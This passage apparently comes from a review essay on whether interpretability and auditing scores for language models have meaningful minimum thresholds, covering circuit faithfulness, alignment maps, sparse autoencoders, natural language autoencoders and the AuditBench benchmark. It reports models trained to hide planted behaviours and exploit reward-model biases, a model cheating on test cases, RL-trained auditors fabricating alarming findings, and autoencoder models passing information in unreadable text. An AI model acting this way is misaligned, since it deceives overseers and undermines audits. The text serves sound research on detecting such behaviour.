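Most of the mistakes under resampling were small. On the task with Mary and John, each circuit answered 100 held-out prompts three times, so a loss of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. A difference that small could easily reverse with new prompts, and Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for counting a pair as misranked, so some of the 18% is probably due to chance. EAP-IG, the method with the highest misranking rate, also produced nearly equal circuits on this task and the one with years, where they averaged 98% and almost 100% respectively on the held-out prompts.

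Geng and colleagues ran a second experiment that used no search method. They replaced some components of published circuits with others from the same model, keeping the size fixed. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 2,879 pairs of these altered circuits, or 5.7%. The median loss was 1.00 point, and 333 of the misranked pairs lost at least 5 points. Under zero ablation, the median loss was 14.11 points, and 10,607 pairs lost at least 5. An auditor who relied on zero ablation could therefore choose a much worse circuit.

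A threshold might still be possible if misranking became rare above some gap in faithfulness, which would then be a natural minimum for any MID. For misranked pairs of discovered circuits under resampling, the median gap was 0.040 nats, and a quarter of the gaps were above 0.107 nats. But Geng and colleagues give no gaps for correctly ranked pairs, so readers can't calculate from their tables how the misranking rate changes as the gap grows.

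About 240 misranked pairs have a gap above 0.107, but the number of correctly ranked pairs with a gap that large is unpublished. If half of the roughly 3,500 correctly ranked pairs have one, the score is wrong 12% of the time above this cut-off. If only a tenth do, it is wrong 40% of the time. The experiment must already have produced the missing figures, so publishing them would be an easy way to find out whether a threshold is possible.

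The cut-off would probably vary between models. Geng and colleagues repeated the second experiment on InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain known circuits. Under resampling, a quarter of the gaps in misranked pairs were about 3 nats or more, many times larger than in the language models.

Some indirect evidence suggests that resampling ranks circuits correctly when they differ greatly. When Geng and colleagues compared the published circuits for the language models with versions in which one component had been replaced, faithfulness under resampling misranked 24 of 120 pairs. When they replaced half of the components, it misranked none of 120. These circuits were very different from the published ones: on the task with Mary and John, replacing half of the components reduced held-out agreement from 99% to 53%. Even with half of the components replaced, zero ablation misranked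 26 of 30 pairs on the task with years.

### Replaced signals and the circuit's surroundings

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model, which may disrupt some circuits less than others. A high score may therefore show that a circuit is robust to ablation rather than that it matches what the full model does.

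To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the circuit favored by the score was at least half a point worse and the mistake appeared on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the signals that the full model would have sent into the circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, starting with about 80% of the eligible groups of connections and going down to 5%. A selection counted as a success if it gave the better circuit the better faithfulness score on both sets of prompts.

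This reversed 96 of the 100 mistakes, including 49 of the 50 made under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically a single group with 17 connections.

The result shows that rankings can depend on a few signals from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that context distortion caused the mistakes, because over 50 attempts even an irrelevant change could reverse a close ranking by chance. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs, looking for selections that make the ranking wrong. If that search also succeeded in most cases, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile without showing why they were wrong.

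Restoration also can't serve as a better score. Recognising a success in the search required knowing which circuit was better, and the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a score that never misranked circuits might fail to identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues argued in an earlier paper that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation, even by mechanistic interpretability's own criteria, a problem called non-identifiability.

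Suppose a model has two separate routes to the same harmful answer, and either is sufficient. A circuit containing only one of the routes has a faithfulness of 1, whichever route it is. If an auditor finds the first circuit and disables it, the model will still produce the harmful answer through the second. The first circuit's faithfulness score cannot improve any further, but a completeness test would reveal the second route.

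*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tests whether two competent auditors with the same model and the same software would reach the same conclusion if they chose different but defensible settings. It uses a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis to see how much the result depends on their choices.

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. The settings included the search objective, the ablation method, the source of the replacement activations, the evaluation metric, the rule for choosing the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a developer might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The statement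 gave the layers that contained most of the circuit and whether the circuit was small, medium or large.

The main measure is the probability that two different combinations of settings lead to different statements:

disagreement = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of combinations that led to each statement, the sum runs over all statements, and N is 7,561. The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour is in the early layers and has a large circuit. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers and has a small circuit. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same model.

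### How much of the disagreement would remain in practice

Fixing the evaluation metric reduced the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, the largest reduction from fixing any single setting. Fixing the ablation method reduced it only to 70.1%. This is surprising because Miller and colleagues, who re-tested the Mary and John circuit in 2024, concluded that faithfulness scores partly reflect the researcher's choices about ablation. In Mahale's data, ablation method and replacement activations together accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. Standardising ablation would therefore make the circuits more alike in size but leave most of the disagreement between the statements.

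Differences in circuit size caused much of the disagreement. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The search methods found some real structure, but their circuits were not much more consistent than random ones on this question.

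The 27.1% could underestimate or overestimate how often careful analysts would disagree. More than a third of the circuits had at least 5,000 connections, and these all led to the same statement. Random circuits of that size also led to it, because they include parts of every component, so this agreement is little evidence about the search methods.

However, a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing if the choice is between two names. An auditor who checked whether each circuit worked would reject many of them, and disagreement among the rest might be lower.

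The larger circuits were more accurate, answering up to about 95% of prompts correctly, but they tended to make mistakes on different prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, stayed below 0.05 at every size. This makes it hard to argue that the circuits are different descriptions of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found for circuits extracted from varied inputs.

Mahale studied one small model and one task, and has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m. The study measured what the circuits led an analyst to report, but did not test whether circuits with higher scores led to better reports. It therefore doesn't show that a gain within one fixed set of settings is meaningless, but it gives a reason to expect that an MID estimated with one metric and one ablation method would not apply to scores obtained with others.

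### Perfect accuracy on untrained models

Interchange intervention accuracy can go wrong in another way. The score depends on an alignment map, a function that locates the proposed variable inside the model. The map converts the model's activations into new coordinates. The experimenter swaps only the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable, and the inverse of the map turns the result back into activations. Researchers train the map so that the model's final answer matches the proposed program's prediction as often as possible.

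The usual linear maps can only rotate or reflect the coordinate system, while a non-linear map can also bend and stretch it in any way that can be undone. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few further assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any program to any network that solves the same task. The most important assumptions are that the activations retain enough information to identify the input, and that for every answer there are some activations that would produce it.

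The proof relies on the fact that a swap can create a combination of coordinates that never occurs when the model runs normally. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which activations this combination should correspond to, so an unrestricted map can assign any. It can compute the answer the program predicts and assign activations that make the model give that answer. The high accuracy is then not evidence of how the model normally solves the task, because the map itself computed the program's answer.

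This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a version of the task with Mary and John in which the proposed variable records whether the person giving something is named first or second. With a flexible map, untrained language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave almost perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. On another task, a small untrained network reached more than 80%.

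These results matter for the 2025 competition because the winning method used a non-linear function. Suppose, with invented figures, that the older method scores 86% on the trained model and 50% on the same model before training, while the new method scores 89% and 80%. The score on the trained model rises by 3 points, but its advantage over the untrained model falls from 36 points to 9. Most of the new method's accuracy could then come from the function. Under an MID for the raw score, the 3 points would count as an improvement, so researchers would do better to define an MID for the advantage over a control.

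The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that had not appeared in its training data, its accuracy was low. Testing on new names is easy and would catch this failure. For one of the three programs they tried on the small network, accuracy also stayed near 50% with every map, though they believe a larger map could have matched the program.

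### Linear maps and parasite features

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the experiments on language models, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also supports this remedy, reporting that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But such variables may exist, and a rule that allows only linear maps could miss them. Researchers have mostly looked for linear representations, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that suggest models encode some concepts non-linearly.

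Linear maps can also produce false results. Sutter and colleagues noticed that theirs sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, explains one way false results can arise. A model may have one direction in its activations that separates two kinds of input and another, unrelated direction that changes the output. A linear map can join the two and make them look like a single mechanism.

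Their example is the false hypothesis that a model chooses between "is" and "are" based on the subject's gender. To use invented values, suppose the model records gender as −2 for a man and +2 for a woman but never uses this value. Instead, it chooses the verb using grammatical number, which it records as −1 for singular and +1 for plural.

For "the man next to the counter", the two values are (−2, −1), and for "the woman next to the counter" they are (2, −1). Both phrases are singular, so the model continues both with "is". Now suppose the map picks out the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes. The two phrases differ by (4, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2). Replacing the man's value on the diagonal with the woman's therefore gives

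(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

The second value is now +1, so the model outputs "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but the swap has converted a difference in gender into a change in grammatical number, so the experiment seems to confirm that gender controls the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Features like these could also mislead an auditor about a more serious question, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. As a control, the auditor could train the same kind of map on a hypothesis already known to be false. If the false hypothesis scores 85%, a score of 88% for the auditor's own hypothesis is weak evidence, even if the previous best method scored only 80%.

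### Fixing the protocol

One reply to these criticisms is that researchers should agree on a protocol and calculate thresholds only for that protocol. Everyone would use the same ablation method, metric, prompts, circuit sizes and type of map. Medical researchers similarly set an MID for a particular questionnaire and do not apply it to others that measure the same symptom. A benchmark such as MIB already fixes many of these choices.

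A fixed protocol makes scores comparable, but it can make everyone repeat the same mistake. If the field had agreed on zero ablation, two laboratories could rank discovered circuits identically and still do no better than chance. The choice of protocol therefore needs its own evidence, and the results of Geng and colleagues are a reason to prefer resampling for now.

Researchers could instead report several scores and trust a gain only if they all agree. The counts that Geng and colleagues published show roughly how well this works for the three faithfulness metrics. For discovered circuits in language models, the KL score alone picked the worse circuit in 34% of comparisons, pooling the three ablation methods and excluding ties in held-out performance. All three metrics picked the same circuit in about half of these comparisons, and they were wrong in 21% of those. Requiring agreement therefore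 lowers the error rate but leaves about half of the comparisons undecided. The circuits made by replacing components differed more from one another, and for these the three metrics were wrong in only 7% of the comparisons on which they agreed.

Agreement between ablation methods might be a stronger test than agreement between metrics, because metrics calculated from the same ablated run are all affected by its distortions. Geng and colleagues don't report how often the three ablation methods agree on a wrong ranking.

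Mahale proposes a more general rule. Before filing a conclusion about a model, a developer would list every defensible setting, cite a source for each, and publish the share of settings that lead to the most common conclusion. A regulator could then require a minimum share without deciding which setting is correct. The Mary and John statements reached 41.1%, below the study's loosest requirement of 80%.

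The same rule could apply to gains. Someone who reports a rise in faithfulness from 0.85 to 0.88 could also report the percentage of reasonable settings in which the new method scores higher. If it scores higher in 95% of them, the direction of the gain is fairly secure, and researchers can ask whether its size matters to auditors. If the figure is 55%, an MID would have little use. The percentage would not reveal a mistake common to every setting. A developer could also raise it by leaving out unfavourable settings, so somebody else would have to check which settings were included.

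### Shared standards for review

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call on the research community to develop and enforce such checks. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. A developer or regulator who read only the first two papers would have had no good way to choose between them.

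They propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of particular claims at any time after publication. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forums and social media. For example, a commenter re-tested the circuit for Mary and John with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, a much less reassuring result than the published faithfulness of 87%.

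Guidelines would then develop from what reviewers learn. Early examples from Lan and colleagues include testing explanations on new kinds of input, reporting failures as well as successes, and repeating activation experiments with several sets of prompts. Another is to run each method on random models or scrambled labels and check that its score falls. That check would have exposed the flexible maps that scored 100% on untrained models. The platform would also record which results each claim depends on, so that if a result turned out to be wrong, researchers could find the claims that relied on it.

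One objection is that practical success, such as helping auditors find hidden behaviour, should be enough. Lan and colleagues reply that somebody still has to define success and make sure the test represents real use. Another objection is that standards could discourage new ideas in a young field, so Lan and colleagues would keep the requirements minimal and open to revision. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound.

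The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues have not tested whether it would improve anyone's judgement. Their guidelines set no minimum gain for any score. The guidelines could still make a threshold easier to establish, because a study linking faithfulness to audit results could exclude scores that failed the basic checks.

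## Whether better tools and scores lead to better audits

If better scores usually lead to more successful audits, researchers can calibrate the scores and set a minimal important difference (MID). If they usually don't, measuring audits directly makes more sense. The four views disagree about whether better scores lead to better audits, partly because they draw on two kinds of experiment.

Most of the published evidence comes from experiments that give auditors different tools, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a set of prompting techniques, and compare how often the auditors succeed. These experiments can show which tool to use, but the tools differ in many ways besides their scores. Other experiments could give auditors the same tool at several levels of quality, for example an SAE taken from several points in its training. Only this design can show how much auditors' success rate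 changes when a score rises by 0.03, which we need to know to set an MID.

### The AuditBench experiment

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

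The researchers planted the behaviour in half of the models with example conversations in which an AI model displayed it, and in the other half with 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained all of them to conceal it, using a weaker form of concealment training on half and a stronger form on the rest. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of planting method and concealment training.

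The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target model and in most set-ups also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each target model in each of 13 set-ups, about 11,600 in total.

The benchmark allows ten guesses, which makes it easier than a real audit. An auditor with one correct suspicion and nine wrong ones counts as successful, but a developer would have to investigate all ten. Every target model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a tool leads an auditor to report a problem in a harmless model.

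### What the tools added

The table shows success across all 56 models for the set-ups with published overall figures.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
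| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, the target writes the message a user might send next. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the target's answer. These techniques are black-box, so they don't need access to the target's activations. In the batch versions, a separate language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the tool returns all the target's responses together.

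Batch text completion raised success by 22.5 percentage points, far more than the 5 points that the developer in the earlier invented example required. Offering the same technique one prompt at a time did not help. The gain therefore came from how the auditor received the technique, which no measure of the technique's accuracy would have captured. Batching may have helped partly because tool outputs don't count towards the auditor's 25,000 tokens, so a batch gives it much more evidence within the same token limit.

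White-box tools read or change the target's activations. AuditBench includes five:

- an SAE;
- the logit lens, which shows what tokens the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer;
- an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words;
- two kinds of steering, which add a chosen direction to the activations to make the model more open.

The easiest models to audit were those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On these, the white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training, the tools changed average success by less than a percentage point. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

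The four groups are equally large, so the average effect of white-box tools on the whole benchmark was close to zero. Steering towards honesty pulled the average down, scoring 13.2 points below chat alone. The other four white-box tools raised success by about 3 points on average. Activation oracles and steering based on prefilled confessions did best. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group of models.

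The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none added more than 2.1 points. Each set-up had 224 audits on this group. If about a quarter of them succeed, chance can produce a difference of up to about 8 points between two set-ups. A gain of 2.1 points could therefore easily be noise, and a real gain of 5 points could go unnoticed. All 12 tools also share one baseline, so a lucky set of audits with chat alone would make every tool look worse.

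AuditBench shows that several white-box tools add little for this auditor, but someone who values near-complete explanations could fairly object that none of these tools comes close to providing one. AuditBench doesn't test what a much more complete explanation would add.

The averages also hide large effects on particular behaviours. One target model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. The auditor did better still with the activation oracle, which led to 14 successes, and batch text completion, which led to 15. White-box tools did not help with the model that favoured people from Anthropic, but with batch user sampling the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of another.

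Petri's summaries lowered the success rate overall. They raised successes from 17 of 64 audits to 41 for one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 for another, withholding information to protect animals. On these results, a developer choosing one standard tool would reject the summaries, though one who mainly worried about a model agreeing with mistaken users might want them.

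### Why good evidence did not always help the auditor

Some tools that did well when tested alone failed to help the agent that used them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

One problem is that auditors don't use a tool enough, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the audits that offered single-prompt text completion, the auditor never tried it. The batch version reliably exposed some of the behaviours planted with documents, but auditors with the single-prompt version found those behaviours only about 15% of the time. Auditors with prefilling often started the target's response with words it would probably have said anyway.

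Another cause is distraction. Auditors who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as auditors with chat alone. In half of these audits, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries that auditors with chat alone almost never suspected, such as that the target wanted to preserve itself. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

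Finally, an auditor can have the right evidence and fail to work out what it means, because it is much easier to see that evidence fits a suspicion than to come up with the suspicion. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE showed features about input and output formats in competitive programming, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the auditors asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating.

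These causes affect how large a gain in a tool's own score must be to matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool produces clear evidence for 40% of the behaviours that an auditor would otherwise miss. The auditor uses the tool in a third of audits and draws the right conclusion from clear evidence half of the time. The tool then adds

0.40 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points of success on those behaviours. If researchers improve the tool until it produces clear evidence for 50% of them, success rises by only another 1.7 points. To raise success by 5 points, the share with clear evidence would have to rise by 30 points. If the auditor always used the tool and drew the right conclusion nine times out of ten, an increase of less than 6 points would be enough. The MID for the same score would differ by a factor of more than five between the two auditors.

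### Cheap tests of tools during development

Full audits were too expensive to run for every design choice, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools using two cheaper tests. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all of a tool's outputs in a single prompt and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told the planted behaviour, reads the outputs one at a time, and judges whether each would reveal the behaviour or point an auditor in the right direction. A tool passes this evidence test on a target model if at least 10% of its outputs count as strong evidence.

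Both tests are closer to an auditor's needs than faithfulness or reconstruction error, but they leave out parts of the task. Neither measures whether an auditor would choose to use the tool. The judge in the evidence test already knows the answer, so it doesn't have to think of the right hypothesis and false leads can't distract it.

This may explain why steering towards honesty did so badly. The researchers tried nine steering strengths on their development models and chose the one that gave the best balance of strong evidence and coherent text. A judge who knows the planted behaviour treats a false confession as an output without evidence, but an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour may spend the rest of the investigation on it. Even after the researchers tuned it on the evidence test, steering lowered the success of real audits by 13 points.

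The quick tests also used different inputs from the audits. For the SAE, the test used features from a single prompt that asked the target about its goal, while the auditor received features from 50 prompts. All 12 development models had the weaker concealment training, and the white-box tools showed a clear average gain only on models with that training. The tuning may simply have suited models trained that way.

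The tuning experiments contained most of what an MID study would need, because they tested each tool at different quality levels. Besides the nine steering strengths, the researchers tried 11 settings for filtering SAE features and 15 for the logit lens, and measured how much strong evidence each setting produced. But the published audits used only the chosen settings, so they don't show how success changes with the amount of evidence. Running 16 audits on each of the 12 development models at all nine steering strengths would take 1,728 audits, about 15% of the number in the main experiment.

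### Better auditors with the same tools

An MID also depends on who uses the tool. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, the model AuditBench uses as its auditor, to investigate models whose hidden behaviours came from written instructions. The trained model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement carried over to AuditBench's target models, which are harder to audit because their behaviours come from training.

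A better auditor could lower or raise the MID. It might use a tool more often and interpret its output better, so a smaller gain in the tool's score would be enough to matter. Or it might find most behaviours through conversation alone, leaving fewer for any tool to reveal. Researchers would need to check an MID estimated with the original Haiku 4.5 before applying it to the trained version.

The training also exposed a weakness in the obvious anchor for an MID study, which is whether the auditor finds the planted behaviour. Rosu and Wang first rewarded the auditor for findings that looked concerning, then tried a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. Both times, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, but they also needed to include harmless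 targets to keep false accusations rare. AuditBench has no harmless targets, so an auditor trained to do well on it might learn to do the same.

### Sparse autoencoder scores and practical tasks

Much of the evidence on whether interpretability scores matter comes from practical tasks smaller than an audit. SAEBench, the set of tests whose noise Chanin measured, is partly meant to test whether the usual SAE scores for sparsity and fidelity (accurate reconstruction) predict success on such tasks.

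Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each and between 20 and 1,000 active at a time. They tested the SAEs on tasks such as removing a bias from a classifier, changing one fact without changing related ones, and making a model forget hazardous biology. Gains in sparsity and fidelity did not reliably lead to better results on these tasks.

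The clearest example is the Matryoshka design, which arranges features in nested groups. It did slightly worse than other designs on the usual scores, but at typical levels of sparsity it was best on five of the eight SAEBench measures. Its advantage grew as the SAEs got larger. Chanin later found some of those measures unreliable. A researcher who chose between designs by fidelity would have rejected Matryoshka, so no gain in fidelity, however large, would have been a useful guide for this choice.

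Feature absorption helps explain how this can happen. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" needs to activate both on text about pigs. It can activate just one by learning a "pig" feature that also carries the information about mammals, and a "mammal" feature that stays off for pigs. The SAE is then sparser and reconstructs the activations just as well, so its score improves. But anyone who uses the "mammal" feature to find texts about mammals will miss the pigs. Similarly, a feature that seemed to detect deception could miss deception about test results because a more specific feature had absorbed it, and an auditor would have no warning.

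Many SAEBench measures also vary with sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs at several levels of sparsity, since an apparent improvement at one level may only mean that the new SAE uses more features. An MID study would have to hold sparsity fixed, or it would attribute the effect of extra features to better reconstruction.

Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, and Google DeepMind's team found much the same with its classifiers. An improvement in SAEs therefore matters for monitoring only if it closes the gap with an ordinary classifier. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour can't use an ordinary classifier, because nobody has examples of the behaviour to train it on.

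### Auditing with individual neurons

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested the model's own neurons as a simpler alternative to SAEs. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. They chose relevant neurons by looking at the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions of them, and the words they tend to promote. This requires no labelled examples or further training.

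For auditing, they compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors (behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). The comparison requires access to the original model, which a developer will usually have but an outside auditor may not.

Neurons are also evidence that fidelity can be a poor guide to usefulness. The contributions of all the neurons in an MLP block add up to exactly what the block computes, apart from a constant, so they have no reconstruction error. If fidelity determined usefulness, neurons should beat SAEs and other approximations at every task. In the tests, neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as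 trained steering methods. These results compare neurons with other tools, so they don't measure how much an auditor would gain from better descriptions of the neurons.

### Natural language autoencoders at different stages of training

The closest thing to a series of score levels for one auditing tool comes from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the tools that turn activations into text and back. An NLA consists of two language models. One reads an activation h and writes a short explanation, and the other reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation as ĥ. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

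FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of text, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of training steps added roughly the same amount, so progress slowed.

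To check whether the explanations improved too, the researchers used five tests in which they already knew something about what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. They tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at several points in training. Results improved on all five tests as the score rose, though on some only slightly. On a classification test, the accuracy of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% over the course of reinforcement learning. If the score rose by 0.3 in that time and accuracy rose in proportion, a gain of 0.03 in the score would add about 0.3 percentage points on this test.

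Of the three NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction score throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether a higher score makes explanations more or less informative. The change within each NLA's training is better evidence, although training also changes more than the score.

The quality of the writing in the explanations declined steadily during training, while the rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly the same. For an auditor who has to read hundreds of explanations, poorer writing might cancel some of the benefit of extra information. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, the explanations sometimes turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score continued to rise. The two language models were exchanging information in a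 form that people couldn't read. The final NLAs don't seem to do this, since paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also took the NLA for Opus 4.6 at four stages of training and retrained each version to answer questions about activations. All four beat a model with no NLA training, but later versions were not consistently better, and the version from before reinforcement learning sometimes did best. Rewording a question could change the results by 10%, so the experiment might have missed a modest benefit. Still, a substantial rise in the score had no clear effect on this practical task.

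### Audits with and without natural language autoencoders

The researchers then tested NLAs in full audits of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had learned about a fictional study of biases in reward models, which score an AI model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, while hiding its reasons. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in the scoring.

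Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. If this difference of at least 9 percentage points held for other target models, it would justify adopting the tool under the 5-point requirement in the earlier example, though the auditor would still fail in about six of every seven audits.

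The grading may have favoured NLAs. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditors' reports, using instructions that the researchers had revised because an earlier grader gave too little credit to evidence from the model's activations. They checked the new grader against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The change seems reasonable, but it could only help tools that read activations.

SAEs did not reliably help in these audits. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. An earlier Anthropic experiment by Bricken and colleagues compared two SAEs on the same auditing task. Auditors could succeed with the SAE whose training data included the documents about the fictional study, but failed with the one whose training data left them out. The important difference between the SAEs was which concepts their training data covered.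 Documents on a single topic are a tiny part of a large collection of text, so the two SAEs could have had almost the same average reconstruction error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report audit success by which tools the auditor had, not by how far the NLA had been trained. The results therefore show the value of having an NLA, but not how much a better one would add. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the reconstruction score rises from 0.35 to 0.70 and success rises from 3% to 13% over the same range. If success rises linearly with the score, improving it by 5 percentage points takes a gain of 0.175 in the score. If all of the increase comes between 0.60 and 0.70, it takes a gain of only 0.05. If instead the NLA was already as useful at 0.35 as at 0.70, no gain in this range would matter.

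There is some indirect evidence that the NLA became more useful during training. The researchers applied it to nine prompts at different stages and counted how often its explanations mentioned terms related to the hidden motive. The count generally rose, with a spike about halfway through that they could not explain. The count can't replace running audits at each stage, because a successful audit takes more than mentioning the right idea, as the auditors in AuditBench showed.

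The effect of a better score would also depend on where in the model the NLA reads. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle. NLAs that read from a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model, so raising their reconstruction scores might not have helped an auditor find the motive.

The auditor's other resources mattered at least as much. When auditors could search only the data from the model's initial training, which contained the documents about the fictional study, they often found those documents almost immediately, and an NLA didn't help. When they could search all of the training data, they did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. An NLA did help these auditors. Whether a given improvement in reconstruction helps an audit could therefore depend on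 which data the auditor can search.

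## Whether a threshold found on one kind of model holds on another

In most of these experiments, auditors looked for planted behaviours, but developers need to find faults that nobody planted. A minimal important difference (MID) estimated on planted behaviours is useful to them only if it also holds for other faults and other models. In medicine, a threshold found in one group of patients often does not hold in another.

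### How clinical thresholds vary

*Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) studied the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning more severe depression. It combined two trials with 1,122 patients, who reported at each follow-up whether they felt better. For every starting score, it calculated the fall in score at which a patient had an even chance of feeling better.

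Patients with very mild symptoms needed no fall. Those who started at 10 needed a fall of 3 points, those at 20 needed 8, and those at 27 needed 14, and the average was 3.7 points. Psychological therapy services in England use a single threshold of 6 points, which is twice what a patient who starts at 10 needs but too low for one who starts at 20.

Vach and Saxer found this 50% point stable in simulations where all patients judged a given change in the same way. Real patients with different starting scores judge the same change differently, and a better method of calculation can't remove that variation.

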